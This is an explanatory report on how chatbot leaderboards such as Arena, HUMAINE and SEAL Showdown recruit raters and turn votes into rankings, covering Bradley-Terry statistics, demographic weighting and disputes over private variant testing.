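# Chatbot leaderboards judged by demographic samples and expert panels

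## What is an open chatbot arena, and why do people want an alternative?

An open chatbot arena is a public website that ranks AI models on a leaderboard by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its ranking is influential in the industry. ZDNet Korea reported that when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, introduced the model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he pointed to its first place on the site's leaderboards.

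Arena does not choose its raters (the people whose judgements count towards a ranking) or publish personal information about them. Several newer leaderboards and datasets select their raters, or at least record who they are. Some recruit people to match a country's population, and some recruit specialists. Others ask raters to hold a longer conversation or give written reasons before they judge.

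### From one vote to a ranking

When a visitor to LMArena asks for something, such as help with a cover letter, the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote immediately or continue the conversation with both models first. The voting options are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes. Visitors can also chat with models whose names they see, but LMArena counts only votes from the anonymous mode, called battle mode.

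In *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a keyword filter that discards conversations in which a model's name or maker appears. They also proposed a test for suspicious voters, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users they had picked out by hand as abnormal (for sending "hi" a hundred times, for instance) and 25 ordinary ones. The more cautious setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

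The vote then becomes one data point in a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each AI model a single strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the strengths, and it gives 50% when they are equal. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

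Rearranged, the formula converts a win rate into a gap in strength: a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is A's share of the wins. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, with no ties, the odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.58. Arena displays its scores in units borrowed from chess's Elo ratings, in which 400 points stand for odds of ten to one. In those units the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or 100 points. If B in turn beats a third model, C, in 64% of votes, C sits another 100 points lower, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never met. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other. The method assumes that one number per model is enough, so a model that beats B at poetry but loses to it at programming still gets a single strength.

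With 100 votes, the 95% range for A's true win rate runs from about 55% to 73%, which is a gap of 32 to 176 points. With 10,000 votes at the same win rate, the gap narrows to between 93 and 107 points. Because of this uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues rank models by their ranges. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own, so closely matched models can share a rank. Removing a few votes can still change the order of such models.

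The site also decides which pairs of models to show. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and they weight the votes so frequently shown pairs do not dominate the score. LMArena has since said it shows new models and top-voted models more often, partly because visitors come to try them.

### Representativeness, reliability and validity

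A leaderboard score can fail in three separate ways. It can be unreliable, if the result would change with fresh votes or if the same raters were asked again. It can be unrepresentative, if the voters' preferences differ from those of the people the score is meant to cover. Ten thousand votes from programmers, for instance, may yield a very reliable score that represents only programmers. It can also be invalid, if preferences don't track quality. Even a perfectly representative sample of the public may prefer a wrong medical answer because it reads more fluently than the correct one.

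Arena relies on what survey researchers call *self-selection*, meaning that raters decide whether to take part, so the group may differ from the population of interest. In a *probability sample*, by contrast, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited, as when a survey firm draws addresses at random from a postal register. Chatbot evaluations mostly use something in between. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to do paid studies, from which researchers draw a sample. A *stratified sample* fills set numbers in chosen groups, such as age bands or ethnic groups. Researchers often draw a stratified sample from an opt-in panel, but stratifying does not undo the panel's self-selection. The sample can contain the right number of people over 65, but it will include only those who signed up to do studies online.

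Suppose that 80% of an arena's raters are under 40, compared with half of the adult population. Younger raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and older raters 40%. The raw win rate is then 64%, the same 100-point gap as before. *Post-stratification* reweights the collected votes so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This lowers the win rate to 55% and the gap to 35 points. More votes from the same mix of raters would only have made the 100-point figure look more certain. The correction requires each rater's age, which anonymous votes don't include.

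### Why the founders let everyone vote

Arena began in 2023, when Wei-Lin Chiang and other Berkeley students wanted to show that Vicuna, a chatbot they had built, was better than one from Stanford, according to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile published by Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena. They first asked ChatGPT to judge the answers but found the method not rigorous enough. They then added human votes alongside the automated verdicts, and the site drew 30,000 votes in a month. The first leaderboard, published that spring in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models.

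Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who co-founded Arena, has said that the team asked experts to act as judges, but almost all of them declined for lack of time. His remark appears in ZDNet Korea's summary of Hind's *Gaming the Arena* (2025), a study of the platform by a media researcher. In the same summary, another co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, defends using a crowd on principle, saying that a person without a doctorate can have an opinion worth counting.

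In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, also expected an open platform to attract people who accurately reflect the wider set of chatbot users. In the founders' paper of the same month, however, Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. LMArena has since argued that unpaid voters take part because they care about the answer, and that some are specialists whom no labelling firm could hire. That may be true, but nobody can check it from anonymous votes.

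Arena became a company in April 2025 and, by its own figures, has grown fast. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) claimed more than five million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month. It makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that work with it. Later that year the company, by then called Arena, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and put its annual revenue rate in June at $100 million, up from $30 million at the start of the year, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, but its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

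Conversations also far outnumber votes. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, from a firm that researches private companies, gives 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many of those conversations may have taken place outside battle mode, but the ratio still suggests a second layer of self-selection, in which people who chose to visit also choose which comparisons to judge.

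### Unknown voters, short chats and a single score

This leads to the oldest complaint, that nobody outside the company can tell whose preferences the ranking reflects. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The number of voters has multiplied since then and their make-up has probably changed, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may reflect different groups of voters as well as different models.

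Another complaint is that the conversations are too short. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, so most people vote after a single answer. They can't yet know whether the model will lose track of an instruction ten messages later, or whether its advice will work. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a critique from 2026, concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, and leave out performance in long tasks with real consequences. The 1.3-turn average is consistent with the point about long tasks, but the claim about persuasion depends on what voters reward, and the findings on that conflict.

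The founders' check of the votes was fairly reassuring. Chiang and colleagues took 160 of the site's comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again without knowing which model was which. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the wins against Llama-2-13b, while the students gave it 87% and 89%. Careless voting of this kind narrows the gap between a strong model and a weak one but doesn't reverse their order.

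If voters share a preference for the wrong qualities, they would do more damage, because they could put the worse model on top. Surge AI alleges that this happens. It examined 500 votes from the leaderboard, disagreed with 52% of them, and blamed voters who reward confident formatting over accuracy. It would disagree with about half the votes if they were cast by coin toss, so Surge is in effect claiming that the votes carry almost no information about quality. Surge sells data labelling and has a commercial reason to think poorly of unpaid crowds. But the founders' check also has weaknesses. It used lopsided pairs, where the better answer is easier to spot, and its "experts" were graduate students judging whatever topics came up. Neither figure shows how well voters judge two strong models on a technical question.

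Critics also object that a vote gives only an overall verdict, without recording whether the winner was more accurate, more polite or merely longer. Arena has tried to separate some of these influences with *style control*, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of features such as length and formatting from a model's score. Other designs ask raters for more than a vote. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skill in role-play, raters work from detailed criteria and must write a justification for every preference. *SocialArena* reports that the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons and counts this as evidence against length bias. However, the answers were short and their median difference in length was only three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so length had little chance to influence the raters.

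### Private testing and Arena's reply

The complaint that drew the most attention is about the companies that supply the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million pairwise comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a handful of companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site under code names, then published only the score of the variant they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants in a single month before launching its Llama 4 models.

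Picking the best of many scores inflates the result because every score contains some luck. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above that variant's true strength. A company that submits only one model doesn't get this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also found that the votes and prompts went mostly to the large companies. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 public models that Arena had retired without notice, compared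 with 47 on its official list of retired models, and argued that uneven removals undermine the Bradley-Terry scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began when one of those models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

Arena disputes much of this account in *Our Response*. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. (Singh and colleagues launched private variants for their study, so some of the nine were probably theirs.) Arena estimates that picking the best variant adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a win rate from 50% to less than 52%, and says that this gain disappears as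 new votes arrive. It also says that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so a higher score on it is weak evidence about how people would vote.

Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree partly because they count open models differently. Arena says open models make up 40.9% of its leaderboard data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%. Arena's objection about ArenaHard is fair, since the experiment shows that training on Arena data teaches a model to satisfy an automated judge on similar prompts. That human voters would also prefer the model is an inference.

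Arena and its critics focus on different effects of private testing. Arena is right that any advantage from luck fades as long as the released model keeps collecting votes. But variants of a model usually differ on purpose, and a company that tests 27 of them learns which style voters like. More votes don't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made a related complaint that Arena, in its first replies on social media, ignored the incentive to game the ranking and the information the public loses when companies withhold their failed attempts. Surge AI cites a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard, which answered a question about the time of day with bullet points, bold text and emojis. LMArena regards tuning to the preferences of millions of people as a good thing. Whether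 it is depends on validity, meaning whether voters like the qualities that make an answer good.

Arena did promise to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and to mark retired models as such. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, above all that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. Arena kept its rule of publishing scores only for models that the public can use.

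### The alternatives

None of the alternatives addresses every complaint. PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, links people's ratings of chatbots to a survey about who they are. HUMAINE is a leaderboard by Prolific, a company that runs an opt-in panel for online studies. SEAL Showdown is a leaderboard by Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with human-labelled data. Both companies sell access to raters, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. SciArena applies pairwise comparison to questions about the scientific literature, which require expert judges. Experts are hard to find in large numbers, and *LitReview Arena* (2026), a related project on literature reviews, cites their cost as one reason to replace live voting with a fixed set of their past judgements.

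| Design | Who judges | Recruitment | Pay | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena (Arena) | Any visitor | Self-selection | None | Two anonymous answers, usually after one turn |
| PRISM | People from many countries, with a survey profile for each | Opt-in panel | Yes | Answers from several models in live conversations |
| HUMAINE | Adults in the US and UK | Stratified sample from an opt-in panel | Yes | Two conversations side by side, on several criteria |
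| SEAL Showdown | Contributors to Scale AI's data work | Scale's existing pool of contributors | For other work; voting is optional | Two answers within the rater's own chats |
| Expert panels (such as SciArena) | Domain experts | Invitation or hiring | Varies | Answers in the expert's own field |
| Deliberative judging (such as SocialArena) | Raters who give reasons or discuss with others | Selection by the researchers | Varies | Answers or conversations, with reasons before the final verdict |

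## How does a demographically stratified leaderboard work, and what did HUMAINE find?

Unlike an open arena, Prolific knows who its raters are, so it can correct a ranking for their demographic make-up. In 2025 it launched HUMAINE, a leaderboard whose raters come from 22 demographic groups in the US and the UK. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method and the early results. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All three authors work at Prolific, so the company's commercial interest applies to the paper too.

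### Recruiting 22 groups

The groups, or *strata*, are defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The six age groups are 18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over in each country. The eight ethnic groups are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic in the US, and White, Black, Asian and "other" in the UK. The eight political groups are Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US, and supporters of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK in the UK. The groups overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three.

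Prolific aimed for about 1,000 people in each demographic group, according to *HUMAINE*, the company's announcement of the first release. A sample of 2,000 Britons that mirrored the population would include only about 80 Black people, too few to rank 28 models. HUMAINE therefore recruits extra people from small groups so that each group can have its own ranking. Because equal-sized groups don't mirror the population, it reweights the results for the overall leaderboard.

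### One message, two models, five questions

Each participant chooses a topic from their own work, studies or daily life. The site sends every message to two anonymous models and shows their answers side by side. Participants must complete at least three turns before they can judge. The median conversation has six turns, while Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. Petrova and colleagues chose to send shared messages so that both models face the same questions, although a follow-up prompted by one answer may not fit the other well.

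Participants then answer five questions, each time choosing model A, model B or a tie. Four are about specific qualities:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- how smoothly the model adapts during the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety

For the fifth, people pick an overall winner. The four qualities came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, with six models and rated the models on 30 scales. Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, and settled on four clusters. They had expected five, but some overlapped too heavily to separate.

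Each demographic group has its own tournament, which determines which models its members judge. The tournaments use a version of TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The algorithm picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, so few votes go to obvious mismatches. This means that different groups judge somewhat different pairs, and their raw win rates are not directly comparable. The ranking therefore uses a statistical model that pools all the comparisons and accounts for which models were paired.

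During the conversation, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checks for one-word messages, repeated text, abrupt changes of topic and attempts to manipulate the system. It warns participants, and Prolific removes anyone who receives three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. A larger model, GPT-4.1, later classified the conversations by topic and type of task, but its classifications are not used in the ranking.

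### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. HUMAINE uses an extension, the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which gives each comparison three possible outcomes:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η (eta) is A's advantage over B for a particular rater, and ν (nu) sets how often people declare a tie. Each of the five questions has its own ν. If two models are equally good, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives about 10% ties, as on HUMAINE's question about the overall winner, and a ν of 3.7 gives about 65%, as on the question about trust, ethics and safety.

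Suppose A has an advantage of 0.2 on both questions. HUMAINE awards one point for a win and half a point for a tie:

| | ν = 0.22 (few ties) | ν = 3.7 (many ties) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 54.0% | 21.3% |
| Tie | 9.7% | 64.5% |
| B wins | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| A's expected points | 0.589 | 0.535 |

A wins 60% of the votes that name a winner in both columns, but ties pull its expected score towards one half. Over a round of 27 opponents, with the same advantage against each, A would collect 15.9 points in the first case and 14.4 in the second, compared with 13.5 for an average model. Scores on a question with many ties are therefore close together, and the ranks are less meaningful.

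### Adjusting for groups

The advantage η depends on the rater as well as on the models:

η = (θA − θB) + (1/√3) × (uA − uB)

Each model has a baseline strength θ (theta) on each question. It also has an adjustment for every demographic group, and *u* is the sum of the adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Multiplying *u* by 1/√3, or about 0.58, keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. If A's baseline is 0.1 above B's, and the adjustments for a rater's groups total 0.12 for A and −0.05 for B, A's advantage with that rater is 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.17, or about 0.2. If a rater's age, ethnicity or politics is unknown, the adjustment for it is zero.

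With 28 models and 22 groups, many of these adjustments would mostly reflect noise if each were estimated separately. HUMAINE therefore uses *partial pooling*, in which all the adjustments on one axis share a scale estimated from the data. The scale for age grows, allowing larger adjustments, if old and young raters differ consistently across many models, and it shrinks, along with the adjustments, if the differences look random. A model that wins 15 of its first 20 votes from Green supporters thus gets only a small bonus until more votes support it. The statistical model also starts from the assumption that adjustments are small, with one of average size turning an even contest into about 52 to 48 among decided votes.

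In the last step, post-stratification, HUMAINE applies population weights to the group adjustments, not to individual votes. Suppose a model's adjustment is −0.15 among White raters and +0.05 in each of three other ethnic groups. With equal weights, the adjustments cancel out. If White people are 60% of the population, the weighted average is −0.07, and after scaling by 0.58 the model's strength falls by 0.04, which turns an even contest into 48 to 52.

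The calculation produces many sets of plausible values for all the strengths, called posterior draws. HUMAINE ranks the models in every draw, and the share of draws in which a model comes first is its probability of being best.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro first, and many near-ties below it

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of the draws. DeepSeek V3-0324 was second, clearly ahead of a closely ranked group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The 95.6% figure doesn't account for possible errors in the statistical model's assumptions, including the population weights and the assumption that panel members judge like other people in their demographic groups.

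Other models' ranks varied by question. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and adaptiveness. Magistral Medium was second on adaptiveness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini first on every question in their results, but in their discussion they name DeepSeek V3-0324 as the leader on communication style.

These specific questions seem to measure fewer than four separate qualities. A later analysis, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026), reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation across the five answers. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people form an impression of which model they liked and let it influence their other answers.

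The question on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the question on the overall winner. Leading models may have become similarly safe, or the question may not have applied to the conversations. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of them as requests for information, and someone who asks about football results learns little about a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and recommend dedicated scenarios for testing such qualities. Prolific's *Leaderboards* now also lists HUMAINE Health, in which practising clinicians check the models' health advice.

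### Is the age effect larger than chance?

The paper's main demographic finding is that age divides raters most. Petrova and colleagues measured how many places, up or down, each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way, ranking first among older raters in both countries. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

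Petrova and colleagues do not report how large a shift chance alone would produce. When models are nearly tied, their order changes from group to group even if every group has the same preferences. If eight equally good models fell in random order in both a group's ranking and the overall ranking, their ranks would differ by 2.6 places on average, or 3.0 with nine models. The shift expected by chance in HUMAINE should be lower, because each group's votes also count towards the overall ranking and partial pooling pulls the two rankings together. But the lower part of the board has many near-ties, so some of the 2.8-place shift is probably noise.

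The small number of votes per model is another reason for caution. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each model. With that many, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about four percentage points. For comparison, Bhatia (2026), writing for Prolific in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, says that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. Partial pooling reduces the noise in a group's ranking by using other groups' votes, but it doesn't add any data from the group itself.

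A permutation test would provide the missing baseline. An analyst would shuffle the age labels among the raters, refit the model, measure the average shift, and repeat this many times. The reported shift of 2.8 places would be strong evidence of a real difference if the shuffled labels produced shifts of 0.8, but very weak evidence if they produced shifts of 2.5. Prolific has published the votes, so outsiders could try this.

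Even without the test, chance does not easily explain why the shift for age is about twice the other two. Prolific collected similar numbers of comparisons in every group, so noise should affect the three axes about equally, although partial pooling lets through more noise on an axis where it detects larger differences, because it shrinks adjustments less there. Magistral Medium's decline also appeared in both countries, although Petrova and colleagues picked it from 28 models as an illustration. Age probably does matter more than ethnicity or politics, but the paper does not establish by how much.

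The order of ethnicity and politics is less certain. In the first release, Prolific described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, but in the paper political groups disagree slightly more. Prolific also said in that release that demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking, which is a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that a single overall leaderboard is insufficient.

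### What the group model leaves out

The statistical model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics but has no term for combinations of them. A chatbot could appeal to young Democrats and older Republicans, and put off older Democrats and young Republicans by the same amount. These effects would cancel when averaged over each age group and each party, so the leaderboard would show consistent support across the population even though all four groups had strong opinions about the chatbot.

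Petrova and colleagues looked for such combinations in the rate of ties, not in which model people preferred. In the US, the combination of age and politics explained 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, while age with ethnicity and politics with ethnicity each explained about 41%. The UK figures ran from 29% to 50%. These are shares of a small total variation. The biggest US deviation was 2.0 percentage points, less than the 2.3 points of random error typical for the smallest American combination, which had 170 comparisons. The biggest UK deviation was 8.5 points, in an analysis where one combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 comparisons.

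The check therefore gives little evidence that combinations of demographic traits matter for ties, and no evidence about whether they matter for the choice of model. Petrova and colleagues kept the simpler structure partly because they lacked the data for a more complex one. When they divided the comparisons by age, ethnicity and politics together, 47% of the combinations had fewer than 100 comparisons.

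### Where do the political weights come from?

Petrova and colleagues describe their weights as census data on all three axes, but neither the American nor the British census asks which party people support. The political weights must come from another source, which they don't name, and different sources would give different weights. American polls count far fewer independents when they group those who lean towards a party with its supporters. In the UK, Reform UK would get much less weight from the 2024 election result than from opinion polls in late 2025. The British groups also leave out non-voters and supporters of the Scottish National Party.

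The effect on the overall ranking is probably small, because the political adjustments are small. But Prolific's claim that the leaderboard reflects the population depends partly on the weights, and readers can't check them without knowing their source.

The strata also exclude gender and education, although the pilot study balanced its sample by sex. Petrova and colleagues list both as possible additions. Education may be the more serious omission. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that Prolific participants were more educated and had more experience with AI than a nationally representative sample, even though age and sex matched the census closely. Weighting by age, ethnicity and party would not remove such differences.

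### 23,404 participants or 23,404 submissions?

The paper reports 119,890 judgements from 23,404 participants. Each comparison produces five judgements, so there were 23,978 comparisons. If the participants were all different people, only 574 comparisons, about 2%, could have come from people who had already taken part. But Prolific paid people to repeat the task for each group they belonged to, up to three times for the Hispanic Democrat above, and let them return for later rounds.

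Earlier and later figures suggest that the paper counted submissions as people:

| Release | Models | Participants, as reported | Comparisons | Comparisons per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 2025 | 27 | 21,352 | 21,352 | 1.0 |
| ICLR paper, 2026 | 28 | 23,404 | 23,978 | 1.0 |
| Update, June 2026 | 51 | 23,707 | about 58,000 | 2.5 |

The participant figure in the first row comes from an earlier abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, written when the framework was called DIVERSE. The announcement of the first release gives the same number, 21,352, for completed sets of answers. The comparisons in the last row are half of the 116,536 conversations Prolific classified, since each comparison involves two conversations. By June 2026, 9,681 raters had made at least two comparisons. If the paper's 23,404 participants were all different people, Prolific added only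 about 300 new ones while more than doubling the number of comparisons. The June figures may leave out some of the earlier data, but double counting in the paper seems more likely.

HUMAINE's model treats multiple votes from one person as if they came from different people with the same demographic profile. If someone consistently likes a certain style, a second vote from that person adds less information than a vote from someone new, so the reported uncertainty is too small. The error is probably modest. If each person voted twice, with a correlation of 0.1 between the two votes, the intervals should be about 5% wider. Repeat voting is a more serious problem for the claim of scale, because the number of individuals behind the 2025 rankings may have been well below 23,404.

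The groups also overlap. Each of the 22 groups has at least 1,848 comparisons, which would total at least 40,656 if each comparison counted toward only one group, but only 23,978 were collected. The rankings for young people, Democrats and Hispanic Americans therefore rest partly on the same votes.

### HUMAINE since the paper

The leaderboard still uses the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model and the same 22 groups, but Prolific now presents the results in statistical tiers so that readers do not mistake a small difference in score for a meaningful difference in rank.

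Prolific has also become more sceptical about demographics, concluding in its June update that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure covers habits such as how much people write in their comments, not which model they prefer, so it doesn't contradict the paper. Prolific sorted decided votes into three patterns. In about 42%, the answers on specific qualities nearly all agreed with the overall choice. In another 41%, only some agreed and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one answer contradicted the overall choice, as when a rater trusted one model more but preferred the other. Raters tended to repeat their own pattern, but the patterns were almost unrelated to demographic group.

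Prolific adds that a group preference too weak to predict one person's vote can still move a model several places when averaged over thousands of people. The argument is sound, and the same effect makes ranks exaggerate demographic differences. If neighbouring models in the middle of the board are half a percentage point apart, a group that favours one of them by two points more than other people do will rank it four places higher. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat-tuned models rank higher in the UK by a similar margin. Comparing win rates instead of ranks would show how much the two countries disagree.

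The update also bears on the complaint that voters reward the wrong qualities. Prolific used AI judges to score the conversations and found that longer answers had no advantage once it controlled for the strength of the models. Flattery helped a little. An answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 12% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into about 53 to 47. Achieving the user's goal mattered more and gave about 56 to 44. Answers with well-calibrated confidence did slightly worse. These results are more favourable to ordinary raters than Surge AI's verdict on Arena's voters, but AI judges decided whether an answer achieved the user's goal, and nobody checked the facts.

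Prolific's best attempts to predict a rater's choice from the conversation were right about 66% of the time, and adding the rater's profile or past judgements barely helped. Prolific can't yet say whether the choices it couldn't predict reflect stable preferences or inconsistency, because it has not asked the same people to judge the same comparisons twice.

By July 2026 the leaderboard had 54 models. Google held the first three places, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 close behind. In June the top three were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the paper's winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was still fifth. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, and within a day Prolific had more than 2,000 people compare them with other models in nearly 2,900 head-to-head conversations. Terra (the mid-priced model) entered at 27th, Luna (the cheapest) at 36th and Sol (the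 most capable at technical work) at 38th. All three ranked below OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Chat, which was 11th.

Bhatia attributes this partly to what people talk about. Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations involve requests for technical help, and about four in ten votes on task performance are ties, since most leading models can plan a trip competently. Raters then often choose based on how the conversation feels, and they found the GPT-5.6 models brief and rather cold. HUMAINE's ranking is therefore most relevant to everyday conversation and gives little information about programming or research, where Sol's extra ability would matter.

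## Whom do the voters on Scale's SEAL Showdown represent?

Scale AI already had a large workforce that helps to train AI models, and it knew these workers' ages, countries and education, so it did not have to recruit a panel for its leaderboard. In September 2025 it opened SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the workers' votes. SEAL stands for Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, a research group that Scale launched in 2023 (Liu, *Introducing Scale Labs*, 2026). Scale sells data to AI developers whose models it ranks, although OpenAI was already phasing out its work with Scale three months before Showdown opened, according to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*.

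### A vote in the middle of a conversation

The workers, whom Scale calls contributors, find tasks on a platform named Outlier. They also get a free chat application, where they can talk to models from several companies and switch between them freely. At launch this application was Playground, and by March 2026 the comparisons took place in one called ChatLab.

According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally invites a user to compare two answers. The user can decline before either answer appears, without seeing how difficult the comparison is. A user who accepts gets one answer from the model they were already using and one from another model, without knowing which is which. They can vote for left, right, both good or both bad. The application then reveals the models' names, and the conversation continues from the winning answer, or from the original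 model's answer after a tie.

The application also nudges users to switch to the winning model. By March 2026 it switched them automatically, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*. Either way, users have a reason to vote honestly, because they have to carry on with the model they chose. Arena visitors who are only trying out models have less reason to do so.

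Voting is voluntary and unpaid. Janie Gu, Showdown's product manager, said in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that contributors see it as a perk because they get free access to models that usually cost hundreds of dollars a month. Outlier's *Introducing Playground* puts the value at up to $200 a month. Contributors who reach the monthly message limits can get more messages by joining a programme called "Data Training". The offer is most attractive to people who already use AI a lot.

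Outlier also invites contributors to test the models' limits through challenges, such as getting a model to say "chicken" without asking it to, and recommends trying the same prompt on several models. These activities resemble the hobbyist testing for which Scale criticises open arenas. Scale does not state whether conversations from the challenges can lead to votes.

Like Arena, Scale favours the most informative pairs of models. But one model in each pair must be the one a user is already using, so the system keeps a pool of useful pairs and waits for someone using a model in one of them. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in the application, but comparisons were spread across the models much more evenly than usage was.

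A drawback is that a somewhat different group of users judges each model. If Claude's users tend to be programmers, programmers will judge a large share of Claude's comparisons. Scale's statistical model includes a term for any general advantage of being the user's current model, but that term is the same for every model, so it can't correct for differences in taste between Claude's users and Gemini's.

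### How style control changed the ranking

Showdown calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model and counts both kinds of tie as half a win. It sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and scores the other models relative to it. As on Arena, ranks depend on the scores' uncertainty ranges. At launch, six models had higher scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only three were clearly ahead of it, so it ranked fourth.

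Style control adds three measurements to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ₁ × L + γ₂ × M + γ₃ × T

βA and βB are the models' strengths. L is the number of extra tokens in A's answer, M is its extra Markdown formatting (such as headings, bold text and lists), and T is its extra loading time. The calculation estimates the strengths and the three γ values together from the votes. Two more terms cover the position on the screen and the user's current model.

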